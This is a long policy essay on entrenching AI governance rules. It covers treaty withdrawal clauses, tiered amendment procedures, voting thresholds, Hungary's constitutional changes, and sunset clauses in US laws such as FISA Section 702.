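Some laws last for decades with no legal protection against repeal. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment: a majority may lawfully repeal the law, but political or practical obstacles make repeal very difficult. Formal entrenchment puts the obstacle in the legal rules for making the change, as Article V of the US Constitution does. Their leading example of functional entrenchment is Social Security, the American public pension system. It gave older people a benefit to defend and helped turn them into a powerful lobby, as President Franklin Roosevelt had intended. Governments can get a similar effect by weakening a law's likely opponents or by handing decisions to a body that is hard to influence. For example, central banks agreed on minimum capital requirements for banks through the international Basel Accords. In the United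 States, anyone who wants to change those requirements faces both a central bank insulated from political pressure and the political consequences of breaking an international agreement.

A licensing law might entrench itself by creating a profession of independent model testers, who would fight to keep their work. An exemption for AI companies might entrench itself if the companies spent part of the resulting profits defending it. It is hard to know in advance whether a law is entrenched. Vermeule observes that laws against murder last because almost everyone wants them, and that a law is shown to be entrenched only when it survives a majority that wants it gone. A popular review board may not face that test until someone powerful turns against it.

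### Leaving a treaty

A treaty can hold a procedure more firmly than a statute, because no government can rewrite it alone. But a government can often leave. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are, but it judges for itself whether they justify leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

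It matters who within a country can give notice of withdrawal. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did when he took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. An AI treaty that allows withdrawal on notice might therefore let a president abandon the limits it should place on him or her. Congress can also override a treaty within the United States by passing a later, conflicting statute, though the country would still be in breach of its obligations to the other parties.

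Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like current techniques. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to illustrate how governments might prevent this. Under the draft's *Article XV*, the treaty has unlimited duration. A party may leave on the same grounds as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must give twelve months' notice instead of three. During those months, it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves.

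This last requirement differs substantively from the nuclear model, since a state that met it would leave the treaty without regaining the freedom to build. But a state that leaves in order to build superintelligence has no wish to meet it, so the draft relies on a threat. Its *Article XII* lets other parties take "Protective Actions", which may continue until, for example, they have verified that the state has surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips. It also forbids parties to treat such measures as aggression. The withdrawal clause would therefore bind a state mostly through what other states were able and willing to do if it defied the clause.

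A party that doesn't want to leave the treaty may try to change it instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes another draft treaty on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition could adjust these thresholds after the agreement took effect, and officials could redefine which research is prohibited as conditions changed. Under MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the members of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could modify the agreement itself.

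Scher and colleagues chose a small group so that the agreement could adapt quickly, which suits error correction. But this design restrains the United States and China only when they disagree. If both governments wanted to exempt their military projects, they could rewrite the agreement together, and no other country would have a say until the council admitted it. The draft on the book's website is slower to adapt but somewhat safer on this point. Under Article III, a conference of all the parties revises the technical annexes, but only when that draft's Executive Council recommends a change.

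### How firmly current AI rules hold

No treaty of this kind is in force, and the main public rules on frontier AI are not formally entrenched. The EU's AI Act can be amended as easily as any other EU law, with a proposal from the Commission, a vote in the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, normally at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. These requirements are harder to meet than those most national parliaments set for a statute, and no government can start the process alone. A company can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, but a member state would have to leave the EU to do so.

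California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act are ordinary statutes as well. Both require developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Each state's legislature can repeal its law in the usual way, and Congress could override both. California's law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but legislators could repeal that requirement as easily as the rest.

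Californians can entrench a statute by passing it as a ballot initiative. Under the state constitution, the legislature cannot amend such a statute unless voters approve the change or the initiative allows it. Proposition 22, a 2020 initiative on the status of app-based drivers, let the legislature amend it only by a seven-eighths vote of each house. Campaigners could use an initiative to protect an AI review board from the legislature in the same way, but they could also protect a badly chosen compute limit, and later voters could undo either.

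The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker than any of these laws. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it in September 2026, and it covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *"Robust Internal Control"* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a signatory could ignore it without needing anyone's vote.

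A company can likewise rewrite its published policies. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is one of these despite its name, because it is a statement of principles and not the legal document that sets up the company. A legal charter can be much harder to change, because it can have a protection that Congress cannot give a statute. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, lets a charter require more than a majority vote for certain decisions, and shareholders then need that same larger vote to remove the requirement.

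The AI developer Anthropic has used company law in roughly this way. It created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, rising over time to a majority. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), stockholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent only by a supermajority, which would grow as the trust's power did. This formal entrenchment closely matches the proposal to lock in procedures, because it fixes who chooses the directors but leaves the company's safety policy open to revision. Anthropic revised that policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

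## Amendment rules and whether they can protect themselves

The supermajority requirement that protects Anthropic's trust from its stockholders is an *amendment rule*, a rule about how people may change other rules. Dixon's *Constitutional amendment rules* notes that most commentators think these rules exist so that people can correct earlier choices in light of new information and experience. But they also determine how easily people can remove protections.

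An amendment rule doesn't always apply to itself. In Posner and Vermeule's example of the bicycle ban, a simple majority could first repeal the clause requiring a two-thirds vote and then repeal the ban. Delaware law prevents this for company charters. Elsewhere, drafters may have to prevent it themselves with a *self-entrenched rule*, which people can change only by the same demanding procedure it sets for other changes.

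### Sorting rules into tiers

A treaty can set different amendment procedures for different kinds of change. *Article XIV* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website sorts changes into two tiers. The lower tier covers definitions and methods, such as how many computing operations a training run may use. The technical staff of the treaty's agency propose these changes, and a majority of the agency's Executive Council must approve them. The upper tier covers changes to the purpose of an article and to voting procedures. Any party may propose one of these, but a third of the parties must support considering it, and it passes only if every party accepts it. If the Executive Council recommends the change, any party that doesn't reject it within 90 days counts as accepting it. Article XIV is part of the main body of the treaty, so on a plain reading the upper tier protects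 it too.

The lower tier is meant to be fast, which would help if a new training method suddenly made small models dangerous. Under Article III in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the Council has 15 members, and ten make a quorum. If they cannot reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Six governments could therefore change the compute limit for everyone. When delay would be a security risk, the agency's director-general can change the limit alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

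The weak point is the border between the tiers. Six Council members could vote to multiply the compute limit by a thousand and call it a change of method, because the article's stated purpose would stay the same. According to the annotations, the demanding amendment process protects against short-term pressure to relax thresholds, but it doesn't apply to the compute thresholds, which are on the lower tier. Under Article XI, a party that objected would take its complaint to the same Executive Council. Drafters could reduce this weakness by setting an outer bound in the upper tier, so that the Council could move the limit only within a range, or by making limits easier to tighten than to loosen.

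Many national constitutions also use tiers. Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, argue that tiers work better than a single, moderately difficult threshold, which may be too high for routine updates and too low to stop a leader from dismantling democracy. They would leave most provisions fairly easy to change. The upper tier would protect a "democratic minimum core", meaning the rules that keep elections competitive, such as guarantees of independent courts.

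South Africa comes close to this. Its National Assembly can make ordinary constitutional amendments by a two-thirds vote. Changing the country's founding values, which include regular elections and the rule of law, requires the support of three-quarters of the Assembly and six of the nine provinces. Changing that requirement takes the same majorities, so a party with two-thirds of the seats can't lower the threshold first.

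Dixon and Landau warn that drafters often put too much on the upper tier, which makes the whole constitution rigid. For an AI licensing board, natural candidates for the upper tier are the amendment rule itself and the guarantees needed for error correction, such as secure tenure. The compute limit belongs on the lower tier.

Ecuador's experience shows how much depends on who assigns a change to a tier. Its constitution requires any amendment that restricts rights to go through a constituent assembly, the hardest route. In 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that politicians could remove presidential term limits by the easiest route, partly because the change expanded people's rights to choose leaders and to seek reelection. By that logic, restoring the limits would restrict rights, so the tiers made this check on the president harder to restore than to remove. When a new president, Lenín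 Moreno, wanted to restore the limits three years later, he faced a serious risk that the Court would insist on a constituent assembly. According to Dixon and Landau, he used a questionable manoeuvre to schedule a referendum before the Court could rule.

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law bans amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. Dixon and Landau describe the ban as covering Articles 1 through 20, but the text lists only Articles 1 and 20.

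Even a ban on amendment needs someone to uphold it. The constitution of Honduras forbade any amendment to its one-term limit for presidents, but the country's Supreme Court removed the limit in 2015. A ban that does hold is dangerous if the drafters were wrong, since their successors may have no lawful way to fix the mistake short of replacing the whole constitution. Article 146 of Germany's constitution lets the German people adopt a new one. In AI governance, drafters might reasonably forbid anyone to abolish the reviewers' access to evidence, but they would be rash to forbid changes to a particular voting threshold.

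### How many votes a change should take

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, the economists whose argument about early agreement supports premise 3, also analysed voting thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A higher threshold reduces the harm a person expects from other people's decisions, and unanimity eliminates it because she can block anything harmful to her. But a higher threshold also increases the time and effort people spend reaching a decision. This increase is steep near unanimity, because each member knows the others need her vote and can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimises the sum of expected harm and decision-making effort. It can differ between kinds of decision, which is an argument for tiers.

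In this example, a council has nine members who vote independently. Each member backs a good change with probability 0.8 and a bad change with probability 0.3. In the last column of this table, someone has persuaded the members to view the bad change more favorably, so each backs it with probability 0.7.

| Votes needed | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass | Bad changes that pass after persuasion |
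|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 10% | 90% |
| 6 | 91% | 2.5% | 73% |
| 7 | 74% | 0.4% | 46% |
| 8 | 44% | 0.04% | 20% |
| 9 | 13% | 0.002% | 4% |

Before any persuasion, six votes looks like a sensible threshold. Suppose the council considers a hundred good changes and a hundred bad ones. Raising the threshold from five votes to six blocks about seven more good changes and about seven more bad ones. Raising it from six to seven blocks another eighteen good changes but only two more bad ones, which is worthwhile only if the average bad change does over eight times as much harm as the average good change does good. Requiring unanimity blocks almost all bad changes, but the council can then hardly correct anything.

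Persuasion changes this calculation, because the bad change now passes 73% of the time when six votes are required. Requiring seven votes would still block 18 good changes, but it would stop 27 bad ones. Even unanimity would let 4% of the bad changes through, and it would block 87% of the good ones.

A voting threshold amplifies the difference between how readily members support good changes and how readily they support bad ones. If someone shrinks that difference, no threshold will reliably pass good changes and block bad ones. In an AI setting, this could happen if the company under review supplied all the analysis that members read, or if members feared for their jobs. Access to independent evidence and secure tenure may therefore protect the council better than requiring an extra vote would.

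### Using an amendment rule to change itself

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that people could logically use an amendment rule to change that same rule. Suppose a constitution lets parliament make any change, but only by a two-thirds vote. Parliament then votes by two-thirds to raise the requirement to three-quarters. The new rule is supposed to get its validity from the old one, but the two conflict over whether two-thirds is enough, so Ross thought the new rule could not follow logically from the old. In a 1969 article he concluded that people must be relying on an unwritten higher rule, which roughly requires them to obey the authority that the constitution sets up until that authority names a successor.

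The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw no contradiction, because the two rules apply at different times. Parliament follows the two-thirds rule until the change takes effect, and the three-quarters rule afterwards. The American philosopher Peter Suber took the paradox more seriously in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), but argued that it doesn't make self-amendment unlawful. In his view, a change to an amendment rule is valid if the people and officials who live under the rule accept the change as valid.

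Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players take turns proposing changes to the rules. Some rules start as "immutable", but players can vote unanimously to make one of them mutable and then amend it by the ordinary procedure. This two-step process is harmless in Nomic because the first step needs everyone's consent, but it is a problem when the first step is easier than the change it makes possible.

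Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, explain that local school bond and tax measures in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a statewide ballot proposition could change that requirement with a bare majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 proposed lowering the threshold for school measures to 55%. It passed with 53.4% of the vote, less than either the old threshold or the new one.

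The economists Barberà and Jackson asked which voting rules would last if people could vote to replace them. They call a rule *self-stable* if no alternative has enough supporters to replace it under the rule itself. For example, a rule that requires five votes for any change is self-stable if no alternative has five members who prefer it. In their model, members do not yet know which proposals will come up, but each knows roughly how often they will want change. Members want outcomes to match their own preferences as often as possible.

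Suppose the nine-member council decides everything by five votes, including its own voting rule. Five members are cautious and expect to support one proposal in ten. The other four are keen and expect to support nine in ten. Under the five-vote rule, the four keen members can pass a change by winning over one cautious member, even if the other four cautious members oppose it. The cautious members would do best with a threshold of seven, because any change would then need at least three of them. They have the five votes to raise the threshold, so the five-vote rule isn't self-stable. The seven-vote rule is self-stable, because only the four keen members want to lower it and they would need three more votes.

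The council could also keep the five-vote rule for ordinary business and require six votes to change that rule, which would leave the cautious members one vote short. Barberà and Jackson prove that some self-stable combination of an ordinary rule and an amendment rule always exists. They call it "dangerously simplistic" to use the same threshold for both, since in many societies no such threshold would be self-stable. They also assume that the higher threshold applies to changing the threshold itself. If five members could vote to abolish the six-vote requirement, it would offer no protection.

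A self-stable rule isn't necessarily a good one, and Barberà and Jackson don't claim to show which rules are better. A rule's stability also depends on who the members are. If one of the keen members became cautious, the council would have six votes for abandoning its five-vote rule. An actor who can replace members or change what they want can therefore make a stable rule unstable without amending its text.

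### Hungary's four-fifths rule

In 2010, Hungary's new government removed a procedural safeguard, Article 24(5), that did not explicitly protect itself from amendment. The constitution in force since 1989 was unusually easy to amend. As Kovács and Tóth (2011) explain in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, two-thirds of the single-chamber parliament (258 of 386 members) could change any part of it without a referendum or other ratification. In the mid-1990s, a coalition with two-thirds of the seats gave up some of this power by adding Article 24(5), which required a four-fifths vote (309 members) to set the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. Parliament could still adopt the new constitution itself by a two-thirds vote.

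In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 263 seats. That was five more than they needed to amend the constitution, but 46 fewer than Article 24(5) required. On 5 July parliament repealed Article 24(5) by a two-thirds vote. The governing bloc then passed a new constitution in April 2011 without any other party's votes. Scheppele (2013), who had advised the Hungarian parliament on constitutional drafting in the 1990s, described the repeal in testimony to a US government commission.

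The political theorist Andrew Arato, who had taken part in the 1990s drafting effort, thinks the repeal was illegal. In *Arato on Constitution Making in Hungary and the 4/5 Rule* (2011), he admits that Article 24(5) did not mention itself. He argues that it must have covered itself implicitly, because otherwise parliament could have removed the four-fifths requirement by a two-thirds vote at any time. He adds that Germany's Article 79(3) does not mention itself either, but lawyers still read it as covering itself.

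Arato's case is weaker because the drafters had meant the four-fifths requirement to expire, but mistakenly put the expiry date only in accompanying legislation, not in the constitution. Arato replies that Fidesz treated the clause as valid by repealing it when it could have ignored it. No court settled the matter, because the opposition never brought a case and the Constitutional Court had already decided that it had no power to review constitutional amendments.

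Clearer wording would have strengthened the legal case, but it probably would not have stopped the government. Fidesz could still amend any other article with a two-thirds vote, and Scheppele counts twelve constitutional amendments in its first year in government. It could have rewritten the old constitution piece by piece without calling the result new. Arato himself, in *Orbán's (Counter-)Revolution of the Voting Booth* (2011), calls the new constitution an amendment package masquerading as something greater. A safeguard against replacing a constitution does little if amendments can achieve the same result.

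Scheppele blames an easy amendment rule combined with a disproportionate election law, which turned 53% of the vote into 68% of the seats. The two-thirds threshold was meant to ensure broad agreement, but one party list reached it with just over half the vote. She also notes that the governing parties voted as a bloc on every issue. If six members of the nine-member council likewise always voted together, and the bloc had the same 0.3 chance of backing a bad change as a single member, a six-vote threshold would let through 30% of bad changes, compared with 2.5% when all nine vote independently. Raising the threshold to seven would cut this only to about 20%, assuming the other three members still voted independently.

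The treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website has a similar weakness, because a high threshold inside a council offers little protection if a narrow majority outside it chooses the members. The conference of all the parties elects ten of the fifteen Council members, and each party has one vote. If the conference elects them by simple majority, countries with just over half of the votes could in principle fill all ten seats within two years and hold two-thirds of the Council, though the requirement of geographic balance would make this harder.

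Hungary's two-thirds rule later worked against the party that had used it. Uitz reports in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* that Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in a smaller parliament in April 2026, with 53% of the vote. In June, Tisza used that majority to amend the constitution so that Orbán could never become prime minister again, as Telex reported in *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026). The government then proposed another amendment, which would remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court.

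Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law* (2026) objects that the government gave the public only five days to comment and could have used the existing procedure for impeaching the president. Parliament adopted the seventeenth amendment on 13 July. The law firm CMS, in *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution*, describes it as part of a reform to restore constitutional democracy and says the government presents it as an interim measure until Hungary has a new constitution.

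The same amendment rule let Fidesz dismantle checks on its power and let its successor, Tisza, undo that work, though with some of the same haste. If Fidesz had written a self-entrenched four-fifths rule into its constitution, Tisza would have needed 160 seats to change the text, 19 more than it won. Such a rule protects whatever is in place when it takes effect, including the results of an earlier abuse. This is a reason to settle the amendment rule before anyone pulls far ahead in AI, because the leader might otherwise raise the threshold for undoing its own changes.

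Beáta Bakó, in *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026), a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that Hungary should first adopt a more proportional election law, so that one party rarely wins two-thirds of the seats. She would also require approval from outside parliament for some decisions, for example by giving voters the final say on election laws. If the election law stays as it is, she suggests raising the parliamentary threshold for changing the rules on the Constitutional Court, for example to four-fifths. Magyar's government has said that voters will confirm the planned new constitution in a referendum, according to Telex. A referendum would at least require consent from people who do not sit in the governing bloc, though a popular leader might win it easily.

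### Whether flexible constitutions last longer

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton used data on more than 900 national constitutions since 1789 to estimate how different features affected the risk that a country would replace its constitution in a given year. They put the life expectancy of a constitution at 19 years, which was also how long Thomas Jefferson thought one should last. According to Dixon and Landau's summary of the results, countries were less likely to replace constitutions that were moderately difficult to amend than those that were extremely easy or hard to amend. Donald Lutz's earlier, smaller study of national constitutions found a similar pattern.

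Rigid constitutions may fail because people who can't fix a provision they find intolerable scrap the whole document. Likewise, if one party to an AI treaty blocked an urgent change to the voting rules, the others could withdraw and sign a new agreement without that party. States have sometimes worked around rigid treaties without abandoning them. According to the annotations to the draft AI treaty, governments have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. They have instead adapted the nuclear treaty through conferences every five years and negotiated separate agreements on new issues in space.

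However, the evidence on survival has serious limits. Countries choose their own amendment rules, so a country that is already unstable may be more likely to choose an extreme one, and researchers may then blame the rule for the instability. Survival is also a poor measure of binding force, because a dictator can leave a constitution in place and ignore it. Researchers must also decide what counts as survival. As Kovács and Tóth point out, Hungary's democratic constitution of 1989 was formally a revision of the Stalinist constitution of 1949. On paper, the 1949 constitution lasted more than sixty years, although the 1989 amendments replaced almost everything that mattered.

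Ginsburg and Melton later questioned whether the formal rule matters much. In a 2015 article, they argued that countries have different *amendment cultures*, meaning shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is normal. They used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy for this culture. Dixon and Landau report that Ginsburg and Melton found no statistically significant relationship between how difficult a constitution was to amend and how often the country amended it, and that culture seemed a better explanation.

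This result is weaker evidence against amendment rules than it first appears. A country's past amendment rate could reflect its party system or its politics as well as its attitudes. Formal difficulty is also hard to measure, since the same two-thirds requirement is easier to meet when one party wins most of the seats than when five parties share them. People may also try to amend a flexible constitution less often if courts keep it up to date. Dixon and Landau cite other studies which found that the size of the required legislative majority does affect whether amendments succeed. Even if thresholds had little effect on the average number of amendments, they could still stop the rare change that would let a leader stay in power.

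Hungary fits the idea of amendment culture fairly well. The coalition of the mid-1990s and the Fidesz government each held two-thirds of the seats under the same basic amendment rule, but the coalition used its majority to require wider agreement on the drafting process, and Fidesz used its majority to remove that requirement. A new AI agency would have no such habits, good or bad, and its drafters could not create them by writing a voting threshold into a treaty. How its first members use their amendment power could matter as much as the number of votes they need.

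## Sunset clauses and interim agreements

The rules discussed so far stay in force until someone gathers the votes to change them. With a *sunset clause*, a law or power instead lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. Suppose parliament passes the compute limit in 2027 and splits evenly in 2031 over whether to keep it. The tie would leave the limit in force unless a sunset clause set it to expire that year.

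Sunset clauses are a natural answer to the objection that fixed rules stay in place after they become outdated. People who benefit from an outdated rule can't keep it just by blocking its repeal, because they have to win a vote to renew it. But supporters of a good rule have to win the same vote, perhaps against a company that has grown much richer since the rule was passed.

### Jefferson's 19 years and Madison's reply

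Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years. Using mortality tables, he calculated that more than half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead within about 19 years, so an older law would rest on the consent of a generation that was mostly gone. "The earth belongs always to the living generation," he wrote, in a passage that William MacAskill quotes in his essay for Forethought.

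Jefferson argued that laws should expire even though the living can repeal them, because majorities often fail to get their way. Representation is unequal, factions and bribery corrupt legislatures, and every bill has to get past many obstacles. A majority doesn't have to overcome these problems when a law expires by itself. This argument matters more for AI than the mortality tables do, because it still applies when the people who passed a law are alive and have changed their minds.

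Madison replied in February 1790 that a government with an expiry date could leave the country with no lawful government if people failed to agree on a successor in time. He thought constant renewal would also stir up factions and deprive the government of the respect that people give to old institutions. Expiry dates on ordinary laws would make people less willing to work and invest as the dates approached, because most property rights depend on those laws. His solution was to treat people who leave a law in place as tacitly consenting to it.

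Tacit consent is a weak answer, since Jefferson had just explained how a law can survive without majority support. Madison's worry about a gap is more serious, because if the rules on AI developers lapsed for even a few months, someone waiting for the chance could take it.

MacAskill sides with Jefferson in proposing that major new laws lapse unless legislators renew them. He would also put these reauthorization clauses in new institutions, with a term of, for example, 20 years, and thinks they suit decisions about space resources particularly well. He adds that the term could be measured in computation instead of calendar time, so that a law would expire after computers had done a certain amount of work.

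Suppose a law lapses once the world's AI data centres have done 20 times as much computation as they did in its first year. The law lasts 20 years if they keep working at the same pace, but only about four years and four months if the yearly amount doubles every year. Faster technological change would therefore bring an earlier renewal vote. But measuring the computation would require records held by the companies that run the data centres, and a company could even run pointless calculations to make the law expire sooner. Legislators also wouldn't deliberate faster as computation grew, so they might face renewal votes more often than they could handle.

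### Who gains when legislators do nothing

Whether a sunset clause makes people safer depends on what expires. If Congress gives the president emergency control over large data centres for five years, the president has to win a vote to keep it, so gridlock in the fifth year ends that control. But if Congress creates a board for five years to license AI companies, the same gridlock abolishes the board and frees the companies it restrained. The head of an AI company who wants to get rid of the board only has to block the vote to renew it.

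Suppose that each time legislators consider whether to keep the board, there is a 90% chance that they vote to keep it, an 8% chance that they fail to agree and a 2% chance that they vote to abolish it. Under a sunset clause, the board expires unless they renew it, so its chance of surviving five such occasions is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Without the clause, the board also continues when legislators fail to agree, which raises the chance to 0.98⁵, or 90%.

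The same numbers support a sunset clause on the president's emergency control. The power has a 41% chance of ending at some point over the five votes with the clause, compared with 10% without it.

Supporters of the board would need about a 98% chance of winning each vote to have a 90% chance of winning all five. They could also ask for fewer votes. If they had a 90% chance of winning each vote, the board would have an 81% chance of surviving two. These figures treat any lapse as permanent, although legislators can revive a law later. Still, even a lapse of a few weeks might give a company time to start a training run that the board would have forbidden.

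Many laws both grant a power and impose a check. A licensing board, for example, restrains AI companies, but a government could abuse it by refusing licences to firms that criticise the president. Drafters could split such a law so that the board's authority to shut down a data centre expires while its right to see safety tests continues.

### Three American laws that lapsed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a sunset clause. It lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' emails, calls and other messages from American companies without a warrant, as long as the agencies believe those foreigners are outside the country. The agencies also pick up messages Americans send to these foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages. Congress passed the provision in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Each deadline gave critics a chance to demand a warrant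 requirement for searches of Americans' data. In 2024 the requirement failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 212–212.

Congress failed to renew Section 702 in 2026. The House voted 235–191 in April to extend it to 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. ABC News reported in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) that attempts at a temporary extension also failed, with opposition from both parties. The authority lapsed on 12 June.

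However, the surveillance continued. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explains that a federal court authorises the collection once a year, and that the law lets it continue until the authorisation runs out. The current authorisation runs out on 17 March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone. The agencies have therefore kept the power for nine months after Congress let it expire. A transition period like this makes sense for intelligence work, but it would be dangerous for a power that a president could use to stay in office.

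Officials have also tried to choose which Congress votes on renewal. Democrats won a majority in the November elections and will take over Congress in January. The Trump administration wants Republicans to renew Section 702 before then, because the next Congress would probably impose stricter warrant rules, as Mother Jones reported in *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). One proposal is to put the renewal into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Privacy groups object that members would get no separate vote on warrants. On 18 November it was unclear whether negotiators would include the renewal in the bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

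Drafters could require a separate vote on renewal, but a later Congress could drop that requirement from an ordinary statute. They should also check what would replace an expired power. If Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired, its limits would end along with the authority it grants, and agencies might rely more on surveillance abroad under a 1981 executive order, which doesn't involve the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

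Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006, with a sunset clause, to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants that hold them. About 3,200 high-risk facilities had to follow security plans, and federal officials could inspect them and screen workers' names against a terrorist watchlist. Congress had renewed the programme several times, and on 25 July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to do so again. But Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the bill by unanimous consent, and the Senate left for its summer break without voting on it. The programme expired on 28 July, and inspectors lost their power to enforce the plans. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme.

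This is a smaller version of the gap Madison feared. It also shows that a programme can be far less likely to be renewed than its level of support suggests. Hardly anyone in the House wanted the programme to end, but a single senator's objection was enough to block renewal when time was short and the Senate's leaders had other business.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is harder to classify. It protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. It therefore doesn't restrain anyone who wants to be free of it, but it helps information reach officials, which matters for correcting errors. Congress set the act to expire after ten years. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing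 Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). As of late November 2026, it was due to expire again on 11 December.

The law has support from both parties, but Paul now chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. He refuses to allow a long-term renewal unless it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, as Roll Call reported in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A sunset clause gives this kind of leverage to anyone who can block the renewal, even if their complaint has little to do with the law.

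So far the lapses seem to have done little harm. About a month into the first one, a senior cybersecurity official told reporters that information sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). Michael Daniel, who runs an industry group for sharing such information, later told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from taking part. Congress also made the February 2026 renewal retroactive to the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). But this is poor evidence about what would happen if a check on AI companies lapsed, because these companies were sharing information voluntarily and many had good reasons to continue, while a company that resents a compute limit has no such reason to keep obeying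 it.

The case is more discouraging about error correction. A deadline should make legislators review and update a law, but Congress has mostly just moved the date. When a law is about to expire, agreeing on a new date is much easier than agreeing on new definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. The House has passed a defence bill that would add a definition of AI and extend the act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but in November the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

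### Whether sunset reviews end anything

American states have tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within roughly five years. Under these laws, a state agency closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it, usually after a review of its work. Supporters hoped the laws would close agencies that were no longer needed.

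Legislatures renewed most of the agencies they reviewed under sunset laws, often with changes. Texas, which has one of the most active programmes, has abolished roughly 40 agencies since 1977 and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more, but the large majority have survived their reviews. Many of the agencies that states closed were small, such as boards that licensed minor trades. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed so few agencies.

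Sunset clauses have ended far fewer institutions than their supporters hoped, but the high renewal rate doesn't prove that the reviews failed. Most agencies may have deserved to continue, and some improved because legislators had to examine them. The rate could also be high because agencies' staff and the industries they served lobbied to keep them, and the number of closures isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. This record is mildly reassuring if a sunset clause applies to a check on AI companies, but worrying if the clause is meant to remove a dangerous power.

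Even an agency that almost everyone wants can become a bargaining chip. In 2017 Texas legislators ended their regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses and disciplines doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had held back the renewal to pressure the House over other bills, including one restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called a special session, and legislators renewed the board there. An AI licensing board would be an even more tempting bargaining chip, because its closure could be worth billions of dollars to the companies it oversees.

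### Intelsat's temporary terms

An *interim agreement* requires its parties to negotiate a replacement by a set time. MacAskill's main example of a successful temporary commitment is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

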